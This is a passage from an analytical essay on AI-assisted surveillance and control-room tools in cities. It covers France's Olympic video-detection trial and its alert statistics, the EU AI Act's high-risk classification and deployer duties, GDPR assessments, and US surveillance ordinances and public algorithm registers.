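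Chatellier writes that cases of misuse multiplied in 2026 and that protest spread well beyond civil-liberties groups. Some of Flock's customers ended their contracts. In *La lutte contre les caméras de surveillance est un combat en faveur*, Vogel (2026), an opponent of the cameras, counts more than 80 localities that have cancelled, rejected or switched off plate readers. That number is small beside 7,000 contracts and includes places that never had the cameras, but it suggests that cities can reverse course. Cancelling does not, however, stop neighbouring cities' cameras from recording a city's residents when they drive out of town.

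France is expanding its own plate-reader system. According to La Quadrature du Net, RIPOST extends the storage of plate data to one year and lets officials consult a vehicle's past movements outside a judicial investigation. It also makes it easier to obtain data from the cameras of towns and car parks. Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) reports that the intelligence services gain access too, and describes this as in effect a new intelligence technique. This fits the critics' charge better than the video trial does, because data from a camera that drivers pass on their way to park may now reach an intelligence service.

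### The replies

Supporters can point first to the independent committee that evaluated the Olympic trial, which concluded that the trial, as run, had not harmed public freedoms. This finding is more credible because the committee also doubted how well the software worked. La Quadrature du Net cites those doubts, so it can't easily dismiss the committee's judgement on freedoms. But the committee was judging a trial built around particular events, and its conclusion doesn't automatically extend to a railway station where the software runs for years.

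Supporters also reject the word "spread". The deputy Laurent Mazaury asked why only people at large sporting events should have this protection, when everyone is entitled to the same safety in daily life. If the software does make a stadium safer, those who would withhold it from a station must justify doing so. Supporters add that the law still excludes facial recognition and automatic decisions. That limit has held since 2023, although in the same period the Senate passed a bill to test biometric recognition in public space. The lower house had not yet debated the bill by June 2024.

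The rapporteur, Vincent Caure, gave a third reply, that a trial would be worthwhile only in conditions less exceptional than the Paris Games. He attributed this view to the evaluation committee. Nuñez, who had used the software as Paris police chief, argued that large events have so many officers that they often report incidents before the cameras detect them, so the software should be more useful around public buildings with fewer police.

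That may well be correct, but it means that both good and poor results can be used to justify extending the trial. Mazaury wanted to extend it because it had worked, and Caure because it had not yet had a fair test. Vicot proposed a compromise based on the results. The software would continue to detect intrusions, movement in the wrong direction and excessive crowding, the uses he considered successful, and would drop the rest. Nuñez agreed that the results were mixed and conceded that the software had confused street lamps with fires. The final text does not include Vicot's restriction, though the government could still shorten the list of uses by decree.

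The supporters' strongest argument is democratic control, because each extension required a public vote and parliament could refuse. A lower-house committee deleted the RIPOST extension, and the government restored it only after winning an open debate. Parliament rejected the clause on shops. Nuñez also cited a 2024 poll in which 65 per cent of French people thought AI useful to the security forces and 63 per cent favoured its general use.

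It is unclear how much control these votes provide. Only 54 of the 577 deputies took part in the vote on the article immediately before this one. Parliament has also let the minister choose the buildings and public places, so the next site will not need a vote. Martin proposed a delay of ten days, or failing that five, between an authorisation and its start, so that associations and residents could challenge it in court. Caure called such proposals delaying tactics. CNCDH had already complained that judges can intervene in the use of police drones only if an association brings a case in time. Without some delay, a court may not hear the case until the event is over.

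### Which parts are factual

Critics and supporters disagree less about the facts than the tone of the debate suggests. Both accept that the trial has grown, that its results were mixed and that it does not use facial recognition. Evidence could still change minds on some open questions, including whether alerts fall disproportionately on homeless people and whether the cameras deter anyone from attending a demonstration. If a careful count found no excess of alerts about homeless people, CNCDH would have to give up part of its case on discrimination, while a large excess would mean supporters could no longer treat the software as a neutral aid to the operator.

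Data cannot settle whether anonymity in a public square is worth protecting for its own sake. A supporter who thinks privacy matters only when somebody misuses information will see no loss in software that ignores faces and deletes its images. CNCDH thinks people lose something as soon as they lose their privacy in the square, even if nobody ever misuses the footage, and it calls the decision a choice about the kind of society France wants. The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. La Quadrature du Net sees past extensions as a reason to refuse the next one, however modest. Supporters would judge each extension on its own merits, and would not reject a reasonable one because someone might later propose an unreasonable one.

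The vote also involves values. A majority may gladly accept the cameras because most people are in view for only a few minutes on the way to work. People who spend the day in the square bear far more of the burden, and a government can learn very little from a national poll about what they would accept.

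## The case for use under binding rules, and what the rules require

A majority vote gives little protection to the few people who spend the day in front of the cameras. Supporters of the middle position in the debate think that rules binding the city, whoever holds the majority, might protect these people better. They would accept the tools if a law fixes each one's purpose, the city discloses and tests it, and somebody outside the department that runs it can stop it. CNCDH, the French human rights commission, comes close to this view when it accepts some of the eight events on the Olympic list and rejects others.

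The conditions respond to problems that cities have already had. A town that has not written down what its plate readers are for has little basis to object when a distant sheriff searches their data for a woman who has had an abortion. A city has to test a tool on its own streets, because the tool's precision depends on how often the event it detects happens there. A department that has paid for a tool and announced its successes is badly placed to judge it.

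La Quadrature du Net would reply that legal limits can change, as the end date of the French trial did. Supporters of the tools worry about cost, since a small town might give up a useful flood dashboard rather than pay for the legal work. Raposo (2026) similarly argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that EU law overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems.

The middle position can meet both objections only if the law puts heavy duties on tools that could hurt people, spares the harmless ones, and keeps its limits in place under political pressure. Its success therefore depends heavily on how the rules distinguish harmful tools from harmless ones.

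### How the AI Act sorts a city's tools

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed attempt to set binding rules for AI. It prohibits a few practices and attaches duties to a longer list of "high-risk" uses, which for city tools are those in Annex III. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, with a smaller set falling on the organisation that uses it, here the city.

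A tool's class depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. A tool stays on the high-risk list even if an operator makes the final decision. If a city uses an unlisted tool for a listed purpose, the city takes on the provider's duties, which should discourage at least some of the spread that critics fear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, then requires the original supplier to give the city documents and technical access, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

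The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for most of the tools in a control room. The Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, so the details may change. They do not bind the courts, and they predate the July amendments.

### Traffic and water

Software for roads or water supply is high-risk only if it is a "safety component" and the organisation using it is a critical entity. A critical entity is an organisation that a member state has officially identified as providing an essential service.

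In the draft, the European Commission treats software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as a safety component, because a failure could cause collisions or delay ambulances. It does not treat a platform that analyses the same data without triggering any change as a safety component. San Diego's corridor software can work either way, depending on a setting. A supplier that offered both settings in Europe would presumably have to treat the product as high-risk, since automatic control would be part of its intended purpose. A version that only recommended plans might not be high-risk, even if operators approved nearly all of them.

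The water examples include AI used as a pressure sensor in a monitoring system, and software that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water. Maintenance tools are harder to classify. The draft counts software that detects worn parts as a safety component if neglecting the repair could directly lead to harm, but its road examples exclude predictive maintenance because it is only one of several precautions. A system like Calgary's, which detects the sound of wires snapping in a water main, could be classified either way, depending on how much protection the other safeguards give.

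The July amendments may widen the class. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The draft guidelines use a narrower test, which is whether the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The amendments also exclude software used solely for efficiency or convenience, so how many systems fall in the class will depend largely on how regulators interpret "solely".

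A resident may not be able to find out whether the local waterworks is covered. The draft lets a critical entity demand a compliant product without telling the supplier about its status. There are sound security reasons for that, but it makes outside scrutiny harder.

### Emergency calls

Software that evaluates emergency calls or sets the order in which crews go out is on the high-risk list. The European Commission includes software that sorts queued calls, and an assistant that listens to a live call and warns the call-taker of signs of a life-threatening emergency, even though the call-taker still decides.

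A tool that transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out keywords isn't covered, because it doesn't classify the call. In practice the difference may be slight, since a call-taker who sees "unconscious" highlighted will probably treat the call as urgent, much as if the software had labelled it urgent.

Flood and wildfire forecasts are covered only if their purpose includes deciding when or where to send emergency services. In the draft's wildfire examples, a system that clearly recommends how to allocate firefighters is high-risk, but one that interprets weather data to help commanders position firefighters in advance is exempt because its work is preparatory and people evaluate the result. The distinction is narrow, since commanders would make the final decision in both cases. A supplier could therefore gain a lot by describing its recommendations as preparation, so regulators will need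 to look at what operators see on the screen.

### Policing and biometric identification

Most of the video software debated in France would fall outside the high-risk class. According to the European Commission, this class generally excludes software that detects weapons or suspicious parcels, unusual movements such as running or a fighting stance, or the sound of gunshots. It also excludes plate readers and software that predicts overcrowding. On this reading, detecting any of the eight events in the French decree would probably not make a system high-risk.

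According to the draft, the police section of the list mainly covers tools that assess particular people. Software that profiles suspects or estimates how likely a detained person is to reoffend is high-risk, but software that predicts where burglaries will happen is not, provided it doesn't link the prediction to identifiable people. A camera system that tries to recognise anger in a crowd is high-risk under a separate entry on emotion recognition.

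The fighting-stance example is hard to reconcile with this reasoning. According to the draft, the police list mainly covers tools that are applied directly to people or can materially influence decisions. An alert about a man with raised arms concerns a particular man and may bring a police officer to him within minutes. The software doesn't identify him by name, but that does little to help him if the alert is false. The draft identifies a similar problem with plate readers, whose data can later reveal a person's travel patterns, but leaves that risk to other laws.

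Real-time biometric identification compares people passing a camera, usually by their faces, with a list of wanted or missing people. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists police use of it in publicly accessible places as one of nine prohibited practices. National law may allow exceptions so that police can search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours, and they must stop and delete the results if the application fails.

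Searching recorded video for a face is high-risk rather than prohibited. Police looking for a particular suspect generally need approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. A search for a black Jeep, like the one Memphis police described, would not count as biometric, because it identifies a vehicle.

### What the city owes as user

A city using any high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent staff to oversee it. Article 14 of the Act covers the design that makes this oversight possible. The city must also monitor the system, report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is short for a serious investigation. The independent panel on Calgary's burst main published its final report at least a year and a half after the rupture, and by then a city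 keeping logs only for the minimum period could have deleted those from the time of the rupture.

The other duties vary by function.

| Tool | Class | Further duties of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive traffic signals and water-pressure monitoring | High-risk if the user is a critical entity | No rights assessment or entry in the EU's public database; registration is national |
| Emergency-call ranking | High-risk | Rights assessment, public registration and information for callers |
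| Police profiling of individuals | High-risk | Rights assessment and registration in a closed part of the database |
| Detection of objects, unusual movements or gunshots | Generally not high-risk | No high-risk duties |
| Biometric search of recorded video by police | High-risk | Rights assessment, closed registration and, for most suspect searches, outside approval |
| Real-time biometric identification by police in public | Prohibited, with exceptions | Rights assessment, registration and approval for each permitted use |

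The city completes the fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. In it, the city describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, and how it could harm them. It also states who will oversee the system and what the city will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The city sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The public database contains only a summary of the findings.

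A good assessment of an emergency-call ranker would have to cover more than privacy. Software trained mostly on calls in one language may be slower to recognise a cardiac arrest when the caller speaks another. The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, although the right does not cover traffic and water systems. But patients may never learn that software was involved, and their families could ask for an explanation only if they knew this.

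The Act also requires the city to inform people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but it doesn't prescribe a method. A recorded message at the start of every emergency call would delay help by seconds that matter in some emergencies. A public notice, with an explanation for anyone who asks afterwards, seems more sensible.

Even for an ordinary AI tool, the city must take steps to help its staff understand AI. The European Parliament and Council weakened this duty in July 2026, so employers no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge. A city could comply by offering a short course and still have operators who don't know how often their software is wrong.

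### When the duties begin

The prohibition on real-time biometric identification has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties for the tools in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management, only in October 2026. Suppliers can comply without standards, but they have a harder time showing it. Raposo thinks the amendments mainly provided more time and left the Act's problems in place.

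A high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The 2030 deadline covers every unchanged copy of such a system, so if one city installs a call-ranking system in 2026, another could buy the same system in 2028 and still have until 2030. A city that wants the protections sooner can require them in its purchase contract.

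### The data-protection impact assessment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, fills part of this gap. It requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. One of its examples is large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area, so cameras with detection software will normally need an assessment even if the AI Act does not regulate them. A separate EU directive places a similar duty on the police.

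In the assessment, the city describes the processing and its purpose, evaluates whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures that would reduce them. A city considering software to detect abandoned bags would have to ask whether more station staff could do the same job with less intrusion. If a high risk remains after the safeguards, the city must consult the data-protection authority before starting. That authority is one of the few outsiders with real power to stop a tool, because it can prohibit the processing.

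The assessment has two main weaknesses: the GDPR doesn't require the city to publish it, and the city or its consultants write it. An assessment written after the city has signed the contract is unlikely to conclude that the purchase was unnecessary.

The July amendments let a city reuse relevant parts of this document in its rights assessment under the AI Act, which avoids some duplicate work. But an assessment written about personal data may barely cover the risk of a delayed ambulance or an unnecessary police stop, so a city that reuses it unchanged could overlook the most serious harm.

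### The French safeguards

France set stricter rules for camera detection than the AI Act. Its 2023 law on the Olympics confined detection software to events exposed to a risk of terrorism or serious attacks on people's safety, and left the list of what it could detect to a decree. The law prohibited facial recognition and any other use of biometric data. It also prohibited automatic links with other personal data, so the software could not look up a person in a police file after raising an alert.

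By law, an alert could only draw an operator's attention to something. It could not by itself justify a decision about a person or a prosecution. If the software reported a weapon, an officer had to look at the picture and decide whether to act. This protects people from automatic penalties, but an officer who trusts the software may still approach someone because of a false alert.

For each event, the prefect had to give reasons for authorising the software and specify the place and period. The public had a right to be told in advance, except where advance notice would defeat the purpose. CNIL supervised the use of personal data.

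The prefect works outside the control room but sometimes belongs to the organisation that benefits from the software. In Paris, the police prefect granted the authorisations and also commanded the police who used the software. CNIL and the administrative courts were more independent, although a court might not hear a case in time.

The evaluation committee was the other check, and it reported on each kind of detection. Few other governments have arranged such a test of control-room software, and without it the French public would know much less about how the software mistook lamps for fires. However, the committee could not end the trial, which parliament has since extended to 2030.

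A national rule can cover uses that the AI Act leaves out, as this law does. The European Commission also explains that classifying a tool as high-risk doesn't make its use lawful. A French town still needs a legal basis for analysing its street cameras, whatever the software's class.

### Surveillance ordinances in American cities

Some of the strictest rules in the United States are local. Surveillance ordinances require city departments to disclose a surveillance technology before using it, and in many places the council must also approve it.

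Seattle passed its surveillance ordinance in 2017 and strengthened it the next year. A department writes a surveillance impact report that explains what a technology does, who can use the data and how long the city keeps it. The public can comment, an advisory group assesses the effects on civil liberties, and the council votes. After approval, the city reviews how departments use the technology and whether it burdens some communities more than others. Seattle has applied this process to traffic cameras and to the software that dispatches emergency crews, as well as to police equipment.

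Oakland's 2018 ordinance requires a standing Privacy Advisory Commission of residents to review an impact report and a proposed use policy before the council decides whether the technology's benefits outweigh its costs. The use policy limits what the department may do with the technology, and the department must report on it each year. A resident harmed by a violation can go to court, which gives the policy more force than an internal guideline.

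San Diego adopted its ordinance in 2022 because of a dispute over streetlights. The city had installed lights with sensors and cameras, largely to save energy and collect traffic data. Police later began using the video in investigations, and many residents and council members learned of this only afterward. The ordinance requires a privacy advisory board to review surveillance technology before the council votes on it. The council narrowed the ordinance in 2024, after city staff found that it covered many routine tools. This gives some weight to the objection that review is burdensome, since a board that has to examine office software has less time to review cameras.

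These ordinances come closest to meeting the middle position's requirement that an outsider be able to say no. A council is still political and may approve a popular system with few questions, as Memphis did without such an ordinance. But opponents can use the documents that accompany the vote, and the council can refuse a renewal later.

### New York's reporting laws

New York City relies more on disclosure. The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology. They must post a draft at least 90 days before using a new technology and consider the public's comments. The council does not vote, so the police can go ahead even if every comment opposes the technology. The inspector general for the police audits whether they follow their policies.

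The council tightened the law in 2025 with amendments meant to stop the police from covering several technologies with one general policy, and to make them disclose more about the outside agencies that receive their data. The amendments also added regular audits of how the police use facial recognition.

Under a separate law passed in 2022, each city agency reports every year on the algorithmic tools it has used to make or support decisions that materially affect the public. The report lists each tool's purpose, the kind of data it uses and any supplier involved, and the city publishes the results. Because agencies report on the past year, a resident may first read about a tool months after it began to affect people.

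In November 2025 the council also passed the GUARD Act, a package meant to create an office that would set standards for the city's AI systems, assess them before use, and publish a list of those it had assessed. This would bring New York closer to the middle position, because an assessment before use can still change the decision.

### Public registers in Europe

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened algorithm registers in September 2020. An entry explains in ordinary language what a system does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and whom to contact. One of Amsterdam's first entries described software that reads residents' complaints about public space and sends them to the right department. Helsinki's early entries included chatbots and a system for managing library books.

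The British government's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A public body fills in a short summary for general readers and a longer technical record, which covers an algorithmic tool's role in decisions, its data, its risks and the person responsible for it. Since 2024 the government has required central departments to publish records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. Local councils may use the standard but don't have to, so it doesn't bind most city control rooms.

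A register costs little, and a journalist or a neighbouring city can learn a lot from a good entry. But the two city registers and the British standard do not give anyone the power to stop a tool. They disclose what a city has decided to do, and even a very worrying entry has no legal effect of its own.

### One city with three tools

The table shows how the rules fit together for an imagined city in the European Union. The city has a dashboard that predicts sewer water levels and flags blockages, a trained model that ranks emergency calls, and software that searches street-camera video for abandoned bags and fights. The last column shows what would happen if the city were in the United States and had an ordinance like Seattle's.

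| Tool | AI Act | Data-protection assessment | Surveillance ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewer dashboard | Outside, unless it is a safety component and the utility is a critical entity | Not needed without personal data | Outside |
| Call ranker | High-risk | Needed, since it analyses health information on a large scale | Probably covered |
| Camera detector | Generally outside | Needed | Covered, with a council vote |

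In Europe, a city's duties are heaviest for the call ranker. If the city first uses a newly designed model in 2028, it must complete the rights assessment, register the system and inform callers from the start. If it installed an older model in 2026 and leaves it unchanged, it has until August 2030 to do these things. In both cases, the city must complete the data-protection assessment before using the model.

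In the American version, the council would discuss who can listen to the recordings and how long the city keeps them. It might never ask how many cardiac arrests the model misses, because the ordinance is about surveillance. The two systems of law cover different risks of the same tool, so a city with only one of them could miss a serious problem.

The light treatment is right for the sewer dashboard for most purposes, but connecting it to another system can change that. If the city used its forecasts to decide automatically where to send firefighters during a flood, the dashboard would help set the priority of emergency services, which is a high-risk use. The European Commission would assess connected AI components as a single system when their combined output serves a listed purpose, so the supplier couldn't avoid the rules by selling the forecast and dispatch tools separately.

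Oddly, the AI Act imposes almost no obligations on a city that uses the camera detector, the tool residents are most likely to oppose. Their protection depends on the data-protection authority and on national law. In France, the 2023 law and its successors would restrict both the places and the events. In a country without such a law, the city might still lack a legal basis for using the software, but residents might have to go to court to establish that.

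### Tools that fall between the rules

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, so the first test in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) is whether a system is one. Under the Act, an AI system has to infer from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction or a recommendation. A system that only follows rules written entirely by people doesn't qualify. The Commission's 2025 guidance on the definition also excludes systems that make only simple predictions, such as using a past average as the forecast.

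Many of the alerts in a control room could therefore fall outside the Act. A fixed limit on water pressure is a rule that a person wrote, and a z-score, which relies on a past average, may well be too simple to count as an AI system. The sewer dashboard would be an AI system if it used a trained neural network, but probably not if it used a z-score.

The distinction matters more for emergency calls. Suppose a group of doctors writes a scoring sheet that gives ten points if the patient isn't breathing and three for chest pain, and software adds up the points to rank the calls. The ranking determines who gets an ambulance first, as a trained model's would, but the software is probably exempt from the high-risk duties. One reasonable argument for treating the two differently is that anyone can read the scoring sheet and question the three points. But reading it doesn't show how many heart attacks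 it would miss, and a trained model might miss fewer. The exemption could therefore lead a city to choose the less accurate tool because it involves less paperwork.

New York's definition of an algorithmic tool is somewhat broader because it includes predictive analytics and similar methods, but it leaves out basic processes such as spreadsheets. A law that covered every tool whose output changes how the city treats people would avoid the problem. But it would also cover many forms and checklists, and San Diego's experience suggests reviewers would soon have too much to read.

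Surveillance ordinances have a different gap. Seattle's definition covers technology that observes or analyses identifiable people, which excludes sewer gauges and road detectors that only count cars. An adaptive signal that makes pedestrians in one district wait twice as long would also escape review, even if the delay was worse than any loss of privacy. San Diego's streetlights show that a tool bought as infrastructure can become a surveillance tool when another department gains access to its video. An ordinance catches this only if it requires a new review when the use changes.

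The rules meet the testing condition least well. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test its accuracy and declare the results, and the city must monitor the system in use. Neither duty requires the city to publish how many alerts were correct on its own streets or how many led to action. Seattle's impact reports and the European registers focus on purpose, data and safeguards. France's evaluation committee did examine the alerts, but only because parliament had set up the software's use as an experiment.

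## Do the alerts lead to useful action?

For the Olympic camera trial, the French evaluation committee set out both what the software flagged and what staff did about it.

The Comité d'évaluation had 13 independent members, including members of parliament, data-protection specialists and engineers. Another ten members represented ministries, police forces and transport bodies, several of which used the software. Members visited the control rooms before, during and after the Games and talked to operators at their screens. However, the organisations using the software supplied the alert counts, and each decided what to count.

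### The design of the French trial

Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes used the software at 33 events, at about 70 places in total. The contracts cost just under €0.9 million.

The state chose the suppliers, and under its contract rules all three Paris organisations used software from one company, Wintics. Only Cannes used a rival product, from Videtics. The results therefore reflect Wintics's software more than the technology in general. In *Rapport d'information*, a Senate report on the trial, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) quote the railway's regret that it could not test several products side by side.

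The organisations used the software on different scales. RATP used 830 cameras in 48 metro and suburban rail stations during the Olympics, analysing up to 300 at a time. The railway used 316. Both looked for only four of the eight permitted kinds of event: intrusion into a forbidden area, abandoned objects, crowd density and crowd movement. The police mostly put up temporary cameras, usually fewer than ten at a site, and tested detection of one to three kinds of event at each.

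The committee judged each kind of event on how well the software detected it and on how much the detection helped.

| Event | Detection | Practical value |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into a forbidden area | Generally satisfactory | Highest |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Generally satisfactory | Highest |
| Crowd density | Generally satisfactory | Limited |
| Crowd movement | Uncertain, with very few alerts | Limited |
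| Abandoned object | Uneven | Limited |
| Weapon (tested only in Cannes) | Uneven | Doubtful |
| Fire | Very unsatisfactory | Almost none |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | Almost none |

Detecting an event accurately did not guarantee that the alert was useful. The software could recognise a dense crowd, but crowds form at exits and ticket machines, where staff are already standing. It was more useful for detecting intrusions, which tend to happen at night and in places nobody is watching.

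### RATP's Olympic alerts

The difference is clearest in RATP's figures for the 20 days of the Olympics. The last column gives the alerts the committee counted as operationally relevant.

| Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct | Useful alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |
| Crowd density | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
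| Total | 1,569 | 516 | 75% | 14 |

Of 2,085 alerts, about 75 per cent were correct, but only 0.7 per cent were useful. A correct alert is useful only if it gives staff something to do, and operators did not pass 1,555 of the correct alerts on to the security control room. RATP attributes the gap between correct and useful alerts to the many security and crowd-control teams already in its stations.

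Supporters tend to cite the share of alerts that were correct, since they want to show that the technology works. Dumont and de La Gontrie, for example, treat the shares for intrusion and crowd density as clear evidence of satisfactory performance. Opponents, who doubt that the results justify the surveillance, point to how little action followed. Neither figure settles the argument, because software that is always right could still alert staff only to what they already knew, and a system with one useful alert in 149 could be worth having if that alert prevented a death.

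The less accurate types of alert were also useful more often. About one abandoned-object alert in 97 was useful, compared with one in 141 for intrusions and one in 346 for crowd density. This may be chance, since only two object alerts were useful, but it shows why a city shouldn't use accuracy alone to choose which events to detect.

RATP argues that alerts can also be useful when taken together. The software detected many people walking on the tracks whom staff would not normally have known about, and RATP adjusted its security teams in response. Counting the individual alerts passed on would not capture this benefit. But the law permitted the software for real-time detection of events, and a short survey of recorded footage might have shown the same pattern without continuous monitoring.

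Even 14 may overstate the action taken, because the committee counted alerts passed to the control room for possible intervention. It also reports 62 such cases without giving the period. RATP calls all 62 operational interventions, but the committee says only some led to an intervention. The 62 probably cover the whole trial, since the Olympics and Paralympics together account for 21. If so, about two-thirds came from a handful of shorter events, which would fit the committee's finding that the software was more useful at ordinary concerts and matches than at the Games.

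The most striking claim for the software is that RATP halved its response time. The committee doesn't give the times in minutes, the number of cases or the period of comparison. The response time starts at the alert, so the figure doesn't show whether the software noticed events sooner. Extra security teams in the stations would have shortened the response even without the software. The claim may be true, but nobody could use it to predict response times in an ordinary week.

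### The railway's abandoned objects

In an average year, railway staff set up security cordons for 14,000 abandoned bags, and these cordons can stop trains. Staff have 20 minutes after finding a bag to look for its owner, so an early alert could help them reach the owner before that person leaves the station.

During the Olympics, the railway's software raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were false. Another 81 correctly identified unattended objects, but the objects were cleaning equipment. The railway considered the remaining 21 relevant, because the object was potentially dangerous or staff could not see what was inside it. None of the 21 led to an intervention on the ground. The railway's three interventions during the Olympics all followed intrusion alerts.

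In the whole trial, one abandoned-object alert led to such an intervention, when staff at the Gare du Nord set up a cordon and called in a dog team during the Paralympics. The main benefit the railway and RATP hoped for was avoiding cordons by quickly checking the cameras, but nobody counted how many were avoided this way.

In the 56 days that the railway used the software, it raised 1,552 alerts, of which about 58 per cent were correct. Seven alerts, or roughly one in 220, led to interventions. The committee states that more than 80 per cent of the railway's alerts during the Olympics were correct, but this conflicts with its other figures. A rate that high would require at least 685 correct intrusion alerts during the Olympics, and the railway counted only 660 in the entire trial.

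The strongest evidence for the software is one of those seven interventions, in which an operator who received an alert saw someone on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord and called security staff. The person had been willing to crawl under the front of a train, and police eventually caught them further along. The railway says an accident could have disrupted trains between Paris and London for hours.

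### The Paris police figures

The police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying officers were not yet familiar enough with the software. For the Paralympics, they reported 431 alerts, 401 of them for crowd density. They classed 45 alerts as false, so about 90 per cent were correct. The software did best at detecting movement in the wrong direction, with 21 alerts, none of them false. It also raised seven alerts for fire, three of them false, and two for crowd movement.

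According to the committee, 55 of these alerts, or 13 per cent, were of practical interest and let the control room take some action, compared with 0.7 per cent at RATP. Yet elsewhere the committee credits the police with only one intervention, after an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue east of Paris. The two numbers probably measure different things. The 55 may include alerts that led to steps such as checking another camera, while the smaller count covers only dangerous situations that called for an intervention and that staff would not have detected without the software. The committee doesn't explain the difference, so it would be a mistake to compare the police's 13 per cent directly with RATP's figure.

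The police's Paralympic figures include no intrusion alerts, although the committee found the software most useful for intrusions and the one police intervention credited to it followed an intrusion. That intervention may have happened during the Olympics, when the police kept no count.

### What the software mistook for something else

The railway attributed 94 of its 168 false alerts for abandoned objects to station furniture that the software had mistaken for luggage, and another 35 to puddles, reflections or patches of light. At the Gare du Nord, the railway had added furniture for the Games after technicians set up the software, and heavy rain had left puddles on the floor.

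Some of these errors would be fairly easy to reduce. A supplier could train the software on pictures of the railway's own benches, buckets and cleaning machines, and technicians could adjust the settings whenever a station changed. The software had also been trained on images from cameras at other heights and distances. It generally worked better in corridors than in open spaces, and worse at night. Some cameras used a mobile network too slow to deliver enough frames per second.

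Detecting an abandoned bag is harder because the software must also work out whether anyone is with it. It can miss an owner who is sitting down, whose clothes are close in colour to the floor, or whose legs are hidden by the luggage. It can also mistake a stranger standing next to a bag for its owner and treat the bag as attended. It therefore works best when the area around the bag is empty, which is rare in a busy station.

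The committee raises the possibility of letting the software match a bag to its owner by comparing people's appearance, such as the colour of their clothes. This might avoid both errors, but the software would have to track individuals, which the trial's rules were meant to prevent and which could reduce privacy for everyone in the station.

The intrusion detection software had the perspective problem described earlier. It also had trouble at first with the outline of a train and flagged people getting on or off. At Vaires-sur-Marne, moving branches, animals and insects triggered many false alerts. The fire detection software reacted to car headlights, emergency vehicles' flashing lights, illuminated signs, and fountains at sunrise or sunset.

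Operators had to work out the cause of an alert themselves, since the software identified the kind of event but did not mark the object or person in the image. RATP would have liked it to do so, but the railway preferred its staff to examine the whole image without being influenced by the software.

### Missed events

None of these percentages covers the bags and intruders that the software missed, which the organisations rarely counted.

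The railway had planned to measure the share of real events that the software caught, but never did. It told Dumont and de La Gontrie that the conditions and tight deadlines had prevented it from staging events or matching alerts against real incidents. It did compare its incident reports with the cameras and times in the trial, and found no reported event that the software should have caught. This is only slightly reassuring, since staff would not have reported events they also missed.

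On 30 July 2024 the Gare de Lyon had crowding problems, but the software raised no crowd-density alert. The railway checked and found that none of the cameras set up to measure density had a view of an overcrowded area. Comparing the software's output with the images it analysed would therefore show no error, even though it had missed the crowding. A city that buys such a system needs to know how often problems occur out of the cameras' view, as well as how accurate the software is.

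At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software flagged two police patrols that entered the monitored area. At the committee's request, the police checked whether any other patrols had gone there that day, and none had. The software therefore caught both patrols, but software that misses half of all events would also catch both one time in four.

The committee had wanted staff to stage events by leaving a bag, simulating the start of a fire or walking into a forbidden area. The organisations cited a lack of time and resources. That is understandable for crowd movements, which need many people to stage safely, but one employee can leave a suitcase on a platform in a few minutes.

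### The effect of so many police

The Olympics were an unusual setting for a test because security was so heavy. On an average day, about 30,000 police officers and gendarmes were on duty in the Paris region, rising to 45,000 at peak times, plus 10,000 soldiers. At one stadium, the police had placed a camera in front of a side entrance that officers were already guarding, so an alert there could hardly help anyone, though it could still test the software.

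The railway therefore did not use the software in the two stations serving the Stade de France, where police were plentiful, or in stations where no employee could respond in time. If someone crosses the tracks and the nearest guard is several minutes away, even a correct alert is useless. The software is most useful at sites with too few staff to watch everything but enough to reach any part quickly. Vaires-sur-Marne met both conditions. It had a large uninhabited area without permanent patrols, but officers on bicycles were nearby and drones could check an alert before anyone set out.

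Heavy policing is a good reason not to treat 0.7 per cent as the software's normal rate of useful alerts. The railway says the software would very probably help with many more incidents at ordinary times. But fewer staff would then be on duty to respond, and the trial did not measure which effect is larger.

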